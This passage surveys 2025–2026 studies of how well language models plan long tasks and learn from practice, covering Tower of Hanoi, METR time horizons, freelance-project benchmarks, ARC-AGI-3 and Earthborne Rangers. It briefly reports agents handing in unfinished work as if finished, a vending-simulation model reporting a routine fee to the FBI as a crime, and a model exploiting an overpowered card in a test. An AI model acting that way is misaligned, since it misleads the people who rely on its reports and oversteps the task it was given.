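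A long plan can take little foresight. Gemini often solved Blocksworld by moving every block to the table and then building the goal from the bottom up, which works for any number of blocks and never requires a difficult choice. Sokoban is a better test of foresight, because a box pushed into a corner stays there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for the best planning program. In Floortile, where robots can trap themselves behind tiles they have painted, it solved 25 and the best program solved 21, but the random names cut Gemini's total to 18.

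Corrêa and colleagues also point out that the planning programs typically need a few seconds on one processor core, while the models need racks of specialised chips. The cost matters to anyone scheduling lorries, but it doesn't affect whether a model meets Rohrer's standard. By late 2025, language models could make formal plans much larger than most people would attempt without a computer.

### The Tower of Hanoi

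In June 2025, a team at Apple led by Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which seemed to show a hard limit. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

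The researchers asked reasoning models to list every move and checked the lists with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 discs, but by about 10 discs the accuracy of every model tested had fallen to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, though they were well below their length limit. Including the correct method in the prompt hardly helped.

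Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied within days in a short paper that he wrote with Claude Opus and later described as partly a joke. He objected that listing thousands of moves exceeds a model's output limit, and that models' answers sometimes ended with a note that the remaining moves were left out. When he asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one. He also noticed that the Apple team had counted failures on some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three.

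The objection about impossible puzzles is right, but the one about length is only partly right. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a solution for 10 discs takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models could use 64,000. Output limits explain failure at 13 discs but not at 10. They also don't explain why Claude failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments a month later. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that length was no longer a problem, but the models still began to fail at around 8 discs. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzle had a solution. These large puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because a boat that holds four can carry any number of pairs across by repeating one routine.

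The Tower of Hanoi also has a simple, well-known method, so a player who knows it has nothing left to plan. Apple mostly measured how long a model could follow a procedure without making a mistake. Marcus, who welcomed the paper, conceded that many people also make mistakes with 8 discs, but objected that ordinary computer programs don't. A model that can write such a program can use it to be equally reliable, as can a person with a laptop. The models Apple tested were poor at following a long procedure without running a program, which is a real limitation but weak evidence that language models cannot plan.

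### Do small errors add up?

The Apple result fits an argument that LeCun has made against language models since 2023. If each step has a probability *p* of being right, and one mistake ruins the whole plan, the chance of getting through *n* steps is *p*^*n*. A long enough plan is then likely to fail even when every step is easy.

| Reliability per step | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Steps at which it falls to 50% |
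|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | about 220 | about 690 |
| 99.99% | about 2,200 | about 6,900 |

The same table also gives reason for optimism, because raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% makes plans ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

The argument assumes that mistakes are permanent, but people constantly correct their mistakes, and an agent can too if it sees the results of its actions. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes 90% of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave a lasting error, so the number of steps it can take with a 50% chance of avoiding a lasting error rises from 69 to about 690, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

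Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer also helps. If three independent attempts at a step each have a 1% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a plan can run to about 2,300 steps before its chance of success falls to 50%. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant used a more elaborate form of voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. Their system used a small, cheap language model and made more than a million moves without a mistake, though the researchers had divided the task into single moves and supplied the method. Voting works only when errors are more or less random, because if all three attempts share the same misunderstanding, the majority will be wrong too.

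Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested the opposite possibility, that one error leads to more. They used a task that required no planning. Models were given a list of words, each with a number, and had to look up a few words per turn and add their numbers to a running total. Accuracy fell as the turns went by, and it fell further when the researchers filled the earlier turns with wrong answers. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

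The plans that Corrêa and colleagues checked support a similar conclusion. One of GPT-5's plans, for operating a lift, had 1,729 steps, all of them valid. If each step had a 99% chance of being valid, the chance that all of them would be valid is about one in 35 million. At 99.9% per step, it is about 18%. The model must therefore have been much more reliable than 99% on these simple steps, or have corrected its mistakes before writing the final plan.

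### Measuring tasks in human hours

It is hard to say how many steps an ordinary task, such as fixing a program, involves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives as its reason for using time that agents seemed to lack the ability to string actions together more than the skill for any single action. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that take people under four minutes, but rarely at tasks that take more than four hours.

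METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate at different task lengths. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

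In a simplified example, a model succeeds half the time at two-hour tasks, and each doubling in length halves its odds. Its odds at four hours are 1 to 2, so it succeeds a third of the time. At eight hours it succeeds a fifth of the time, and at 30 minutes, 80% of the time. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with two hours of work. The two hours refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model runs, and agents usually finish much faster.

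The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because there are too few long tasks. Even after an expansion that METR (2026) announced in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that no measurement above 16 hours was reliable.

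The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Correcting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates a task's length, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

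METR's data also bear on the argument about accumulating errors. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord showed that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person fit the models' early results fairly well. People's success rate fell more slowly than the models' as tasks got longer, presumably because people corrected more of their mistakes. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong discussion of the same data, that difference had more or less disappeared by Claude Opus 4.5.

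Random slips can't explain GPT-5's results either. It made six attempts at each task of about the length of its horizon. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only one task in 32. So GPT-5 failed mostly because certain tasks contained something it couldn't do, however often it tried.

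### Freelance projects and day-long runs

METR's tasks are self-contained, and most can be checked automatically. Paid work tends to be less self-contained and harder to check. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and small games, which took human professionals about 29 hours on average. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

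The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. People score 100% by definition, because the standard is the work of the professional who did the job. A second freelancer would sometimes fall short of it, so the human level on this test is below 100%, though probably well above 41%.

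*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, tests agents on much longer runs. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games, and human experts spent a recorded average of 57.2 hours on each. Five models each worked on every task three times, for 12 hours each time. They could test their own work freely and submit it to a hidden judge for feedback.

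The average score followed a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time spent, *S*max is the highest score the model would ever reach, *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and *β* sets how steeply the score rises. With *t*mid at 2 hours and *β* at 1, a model would reach 86% of its maximum after 12 hours. The curve also fitted runs of up to 72 hours.

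Agents that worked continuously did better than agents that started afresh several times, so the continuous agents must have gained more from their earlier work than they lost through their earlier mistakes. However, the curve tracks the best score so far, which can never go down. Some runs stalled for hours or got worse, and an agent in ordinary use has no hidden scoring system to identify its best version.

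Games also provide clear feedback over a long series of decisions. One session of the card game Earthborne Rangers takes an experienced player two to four hours and involves both building a deck and choosing moves each turn. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that since GPT-6 Astra, leading models have on average played better than the median human player and have occasionally matched top players.

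### Work inside the AI companies

OpenAI published figures from its own staff's work in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75% of complex programming jobs for the software that runs finished models. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, as well as its length.

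Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. Extending METR's trend to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the two companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

METR itself had stopped vouching for numbers that high, so Naam is comparing real work with an extrapolation. The 80% level is also very sensitive to tasks that no one could do. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible or too vague, no agent could reach 80%, even on the shortest ones. Naam discusses this objection. A fair comparison would include how often OpenAI's employees finish the same tasks in the expected time.

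Even so, the internal figures show that length isn't the main problem, since agents fail at many short tasks and complete many long ones. If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of work, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 50 minutes. The internal estimate of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is closer to 12 minutes, although it may not describe exactly the same models and tasks.

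### How long plans fail

Apple measured mistakes in carrying out a long mechanical procedure. People make them too, probably more often than current models when neither has aids. Few people could list 1,023 moves without an error.

A more damaging failure is holding on to an early mistake. In a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, models ran a vending machine business in a simulation that covered months. The best of them earned more on average than the one person who tried it, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Typically, a model misread a delivery date, concluded that its stock had arrived when it hadn't, and never recovered. One run ended with the model reporting the business's daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so running out of space did not cause them. A shopkeeper who finds an empty shelf usually checks whether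 the delivery came, although people also cling to mistaken beliefs. These were models from early 2025, and the day-long runs in EdgeBench suggest that newer ones recover much better.

Agents also hand in unfinished work as if it were finished. When Mazeika and colleagues examined the failed freelance projects of 2025, about 36% were incomplete (for example, a video of a few seconds when the client wanted eight minutes), about 18% included corrupt or unusable files, and about 46% were of poor quality. A project could have more than one fault. In March 2026, METR described a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt two card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text programs. Both were mostly playable but partly broken. The tester remarked that AI work often looks good at first and worse on closer inspection, while a first look is usually a better guide to the quality of a person's work.

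People's long plans more often fail by running late. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Lateness is easy to see, but a client who receives a polished file with a hidden fault has to find the fault before anyone can fix it. This makes the agent's kind of failure harder to manage, even if it is no more frequent.

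Models are weakest at work that requires deciding what is worth doing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR included similar tasks in its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

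Training may be part of the reason, because in reinforcement learning a program can automatically reward a correct proof or working code, but not a choice of research topic that may take a year to show results. The models are improving here as well. METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs as "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. Many people would also struggle to design a useful test of an AI system, so METR's staff are a demanding comparison. But an organisation can hire people who do it well, and in November 2026 it could not yet give the job to a model.

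## How fast do AI systems learn something new, compared with people?

People get better at a job by doing it, so an organisation that hires someone to design tests doesn't expect good designs on the first day. Rohrer doubted that deep networks could adapt this way and proposed measuring their ability to do so with a chess match between a computer and a person after ten practice games each.

Chess would be a poor choice for that match now. A language model has processed a great many chess games before its first practice game, and many people have played since childhood. Ten games also teach a beginner very little. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) rejected chess and Go for their study, *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, because both need long study before practice makes a visible difference. Researchers now prefer games they have just invented or that hardly anyone has played.

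The match would also measure only how well each player does after practising, so a player who was already good could beat one who had improved a great deal.

### Final score, gain and slope

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that separate improvement from skill. The learning gain is the average of the last three scores minus the average of the first three, or the last two and first two if the series has only five games. The learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores, in points per game.

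Suppose player A's scores rise by 1 point per game, from 71 to 80, and player B's rise by 6 points per game, from 10 to 64.

| | First game | Final score | Average | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 71 | 80 | 75.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Player B | 10 | 64 | 37 | 42 | 6 |

A would win Rohrer's match, but B gained six times as much from the practice. If each kept improving at its own rate, B would be ahead from the 14th game.

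Gain and slope can mislead too, so finding out who learned fastest requires looking at the whole curve. A player who starts at 95 out of 100 has almost no room to improve. Someone who scores 10 in the first game and 70 in every later one has a gain of 20 and a slope of only 3.3, about half of B's, despite learning nearly everything from a single game.

### Two hours of Atari

The human in DeepMind's original Atari comparison was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours. The tester then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, without sound, pausing or saving, according to a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Atari early*. The deep Q-network practised each game for 200 million frames, which is 926 hours at 60 frames per second, more than 460 times as long as the tester.

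In 2016, Brenden Lake and colleagues illustrated this difference with the game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, gaining a block for each fresh floe, and must finish and enter it before time runs out. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, the original network scored about 6%. Improved versions were hardly better than random after two hours of practice and still at less than half the tester's score after about 200 hours, though they eventually beat the tester.

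Lake and colleagues added that a person who can play Frostbite can also play it with a different goal, such as losing as fast as possible or beating a friend by a few points. The network had learned the value of each move for only one goal, so it would have needed retraining for a new one.

In 2017, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues at MIT recorded people learning Frostbite and three other Atari games. The people played reasonably well after a few minutes, while the neural networks of the time needed hundreds of hours. But the people already knew a lot that helped them. They could recognise a bird, a fish and an igloo, and they expected solid things to hold their weight and water to be dangerous.

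In a 2018 study, Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple platform game and kept its rules the same while changing its pictures, step by step, so that ladders no longer looked like ladders, enemies no longer looked dangerous, and objects no longer stood out from the background. People needed about two minutes to finish the ordinary version and more than 20 to finish the most disguised one. General expectations, such as that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike, helped more than recognising particular objects.

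Engineers can also give such knowledge to a program. In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues described a system with built-in notions of objects, physics and agents with goals, which learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people did. The system wasn't a deep network, but the result suggests that much of the human advantage comes from what people know before they start.

Deep networks caught up with people on practice time without that help. A standard test allows a program 100,000 decisions per game, each lasting four frames, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and searches in it, as MuZero does. Its median score across 26 games was 109% of the professional tester's. In 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached roughly the tester's level overall with a network that used no search.

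Frostbite remained hard for the programs. EfficientZero got about 5% of the way from random play to the tester's score, and the system by Schwarzer and colleagues got a little over half of the way. The two-hour limit also makes the programs look somewhat better than they are, because it covers only the final training run and not the years researchers had spent adjusting their methods on the same games. On the other hand, each network started with random weights, which is less than any human player starts with.

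### Games without instructions

Language models bring a lot of prior knowledge to a new task, so a test of their learning has to use something that this knowledge doesn't cover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designed such a test around his view of intelligence as efficient learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper about the test, describes 135 small games that come with no instructions.

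The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers limited the games to what they consider core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". This core knowledge is close to the general expectations that Dubey and colleagues found most useful, so people still bring useful knowledge to the games.

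Each game also had to differ from the others. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. Random play was not supposed to solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries, although the foundation let it succeed more often on the opening levels. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private.

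### What the human players did

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Participants came for 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each candidate game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed all its levels.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least one person solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. In total, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

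A player's score depends on the number of actions, not on time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the player needs *a*, the level scores

(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 20 scores 25% and one who takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A player who matches the baseline on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, which is 25%.

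This idea comes from the 2021 study by Tsividis and colleagues, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) acknowledges. It favours players who learn a lot from each move over those who try everything. A small convolutional network that learned from scratch which actions change the screen won a contest ARC Prize held in the summer of 2025. It scored 12.58%, more than any entry that used a language model, but it needed about 256,000 actions.

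The human baseline is the median among people who finished the level. It excludes people who gave up, so a score of 100% is above the average player's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models, at 0.5%. The next versions scored no higher, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose very quickly.

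| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores, and the 100% appears in ARC Prize's *Results*. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the 70.3% from ARC Prize. He also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra.

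The two harnesses differ in how much earlier text they keep available to the model. According to OpenAI's description in July, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the record of moves and the model's brief notes. It also deleted the oldest text when the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds only about 42 screens, and some levels take a person 50 actions. The record of a model's first experiments could therefore be deleted before it finished the level.

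The other harness keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move and summarises old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI found that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

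The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning available but contains no knowledge of the games, and the people in San Francisco could also remember what they had worked out. The 99.9% figure is therefore more relevant for a comparison with people. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and it shows progress just as clearly, since OpenAI's best result on it rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

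Researchers at Duke University wrote a game-specific harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, largely because of the researchers' understanding of that game. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI could finish the games. Astra's notes suggest that it did this by turning each game into a compact code that listed the positions of objects, what each control did and the order of moves to make.

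The comparison is unequal in some ways. Only moves count toward the score, so a model can reason between moves for any length of time without penalty, while the human players had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, plus bonuses.

### Why a full score doesn't prove AGI

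ARC Prize had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning when Astra came close to that score. The games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. Most things people learn at work have none of these properties.

Test scores may also overstate how quickly a model learns if it has trained on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving puzzles from the previous version of the test, used the right colour for each number although the prompt never mentioned colours. The model had evidently met such puzzles in training. A company could also generate millions of similar games and train a model on them, which would reduce how much the model needs to learn during the test. Keeping 110 games private prevents a model from memorising them, but not from training on similar ones.

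People who play video games have also practised the genre, so the comparison still has some value, but it doesn't show how well the same models would learn something less like a puzzle game. Skill at still puzzles doesn't automatically make a model good at learning these games. ARC Prize lists a DeepSeek model from October that scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and 78.1% on the previous version, which used still puzzles.

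### Ten rounds of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's test with the game Earthborne Rangers comes much closer to Rohrer's proposal. A model plays the game ten times, and only the better of its last two attempts counts. According to *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, it consists almost entirely of cards, and people can take dozens of rounds to master it.

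The player explores a wilderness over five in-game days and can complete up to 21 objectives, but has to discover them first. The model gets the rulebook and a folder for notes. The record of ten rounds is too long for the model to keep in full, so it has to rely on its notes and automatic summaries for most of what it has learned.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over as many as 30 rounds. They stayed far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 objectives. Newer models scored a little higher than older ones, but only because they started higher, like player A in the table.

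Epoch AI identified two main weaknesses. One was that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 never learned to take less damage, which in this game removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per turn and gets about 15 turns in a day, while a player choosing at random loses 3.5 and gets about five. The two models lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight.

The models' other weakness was that they experimented too little. The best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, and the main choices alone give 32 types of deck. The models could use most of their rounds to try these out, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice rounds.

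Giving the models an experienced player's advice raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. So they had trouble applying lessons that someone else had written down as well as working out their own, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

### Fifteen people and a banned card

Epoch AI then recruited 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. Some had played the game before, so they are not a sample of ordinary beginners. Two dropped out early. The participants played between 15 July and 15 August, through a text interface much like the models', and earned $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Like the models, they had up to ten rounds, of which the last two counted. The best of them completed all 21 objectives.

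In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's publications. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how much it could do. Epoch AI banned the card because a player who relies on it can skip most of the tactics that the test is supposed to measure.

The ban is reasonable if the aim is to measure broad learning, but finding the trick was a good example of learning, and the best human player had found it too. The ban also makes the comparison slightly unfair to the models, because the people played before it and their scores include whatever they gained from the card.

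### What the auditors objected to

Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to review the test, praised it as a game but had doubts about it as a measure of learning. The auditors noticed that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of strategy. They wanted Epoch AI to make the models reorganise their notes regularly and to warn the models before each automatic summary. They thought the test "may measure continual learning" but is weaker because it doesn't bring out what the models can do.

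Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism but declined both changes, because it considers keeping good notes without reminders part of the ability it wants to measure. That is a fair reason when testing how a model performs in normal use, but a less convincing one when testing whether it can learn at all.

Epoch AI added a better measure of learning. A model plays one series of ten rounds and a separate series of two, in which it has to score as high as possible right away. Its learning gain is its best scored round in the long series minus its best in the short one. At the time of the audit, the gains were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a gain of five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models had gains of two or three.

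In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten rounds.

Epoch AI calculated gains differently for people, because a person can play a game for the first time only once. It subtracted each person's best score in the first two rounds from their best score in the last two. People knew that their first rounds would not count, so they may have scored below their ability in them, which would inflate their gains. Epoch AI saw no one ignore their score in those rounds. Even so, a small difference between human and AI gains on this test is weak evidence that one learns faster than the other.

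### Twenty games with hidden rules

Li and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, wrote 20 text games with rules that nobody could guess from experience. In one, working hard doesn't help the player's career, but stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. In another, the player serves dishes to a king and must work out his tastes from what he refuses. Each series lasts five rounds, except in the five hardest games, which have ten rounds and count three times as much in the averages. Scores are percentages of the best known result.

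Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. In this table, "peak" is the highest score in a series, and "average" is the average score over all its rounds.

| Player | Peak | Average | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student at each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.3 |
| Best five students at each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.6 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.7 |
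| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.8 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses for programming. Most of the models ran in OpenCode, where Opus 5.5 had the highest peak, 80.1. Opus 5 did even better in Claude Code.

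Li and colleagues conclude that the best people outperform the best agents. But the top row combines the highest human score at each of the 20 games, which may come from a different student each time. Picking the highest scorer afterwards raises the figure a great deal. If 25 players' peaks were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the highest would be about 96 on average, while the typical player would be at 50. The agents' scores aren't raised in this way, because their peaks are averages over three series.

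Compared with all the students, the leading agents had nearly twice the peak score and more than twice the learning gain. Five combinations of model and harness also had a higher average than the best student at each game. The students were at a disadvantage because they could not use code. In a game about predicting a machine's behaviour, Opus 5 wrote programs to work out the hidden formula. The two best students tested the machine dozens of times in the early rounds and then almost stopped, perhaps because testing was tedious.

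The agents' gains come from experience. When Li and colleagues erased everything between rounds, Opus 5 had a learning gain of −5.1 and another model, Kimi K3, had a gain of 0.3. With access to earlier rounds in OpenCode, they gained 21.3 and 17.1.

How an agent stores its experience also affects how much it learns. Some systems write a summary or a list of rules after each round. Kimi K3 had a larger learning gain when it kept the full record than with any of these methods, though the results for Opus 5 were mixed. A summary can overgeneralize from a single failure. In a game about combining gems, one system tried one pairing of valuable gems, got slag, and instructed itself never to combine such gems again, although some combinations it had never tried would have worked.

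Li and colleagues also tested whether agents had learned the rule or only the answer. In half the games, the characters or objects changed every round while the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5's learning slope was 4.9 when the same version repeated and 2.2 when it changed. Opus 5's slope fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5. In one game, GPT-5 Mini, a weak model, served the king the first dish on the menu in three of five rounds, even after he had refused dishes in that position.

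The best students varied their play more from round to round than the agents did. After a worse score, they set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The human figure is based on only 39 setbacks, and these agents all used Opus 5 with the simpler memory systems, so the difference may not hold for the newest models.

### Tempting moves

Guo and colleagues studied both how players choose their moves and whether they win, using games played by 32 graduate students with no recent experience of them. Twelve students played Four in a Row, eleven played Othello on a small board, and nine played a game about trapping a cat with walls. Each game has a type of move that tempts beginners. In Othello, it is the move that flips the most discs at once, which often leaves the player with few options later.

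A program evaluated every legal move, so the researchers could count how often a player avoided the tempting move in positions where it was clearly bad. For example, a player who found a better move in 12 of 20 such positions would score 60%.

The students improved within about ten games. In Four in a Row, all twelve chose the best move more often at the end than at the start, and in the cat game all nine got better at closing off escape routes. Guo and colleagues then tested four designs for agents that write down lessons after each game. Over 75 games or more, these agents sometimes improved for a while but then got worse again.

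For example, one agent's notes on the cat game already contained the right principle, which was to seal the exits that several routes share, but the cat still escaped through a cell on the top edge. The agent then added about 2,000 characters of advice to its notes, but in the next game the cat escaped through the same cell.

These results need two qualifications. The students' moves improved, but they still rarely won. Their median win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row and didn't change in the other two games, so Rohrer's match would not have shown most of what they learned. Guo and colleagues also do not name the language model behind their agents, so it is hard to say whether the agents failed because of their designs or because they used a model that others have since overtaken.

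### How the answer changed during 2026

Epoch AI's July report and the study by Guo and colleagues both found that language models gained little or nothing lasting from practice, while the students in Guo and colleagues' study did improve. The autumn results suggest the opposite about models, probably more because the models were newer than because the games were different. On ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers, the conclusion reversed within months as the models changed, though the tests stayed much the same.

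The studies agree more closely on why models failed. In both deck building and gem combining, models repeated a strategy that half worked instead of trying others. Their records were also poor. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 discarded their reasoning, their notes on Earthborne Rangers contradicted each other, and the gem player's summary ruled out moves it had never tried. Better memory raised scores without changing the model's weights, so some of the early failures were due to the harness as much as to the network.

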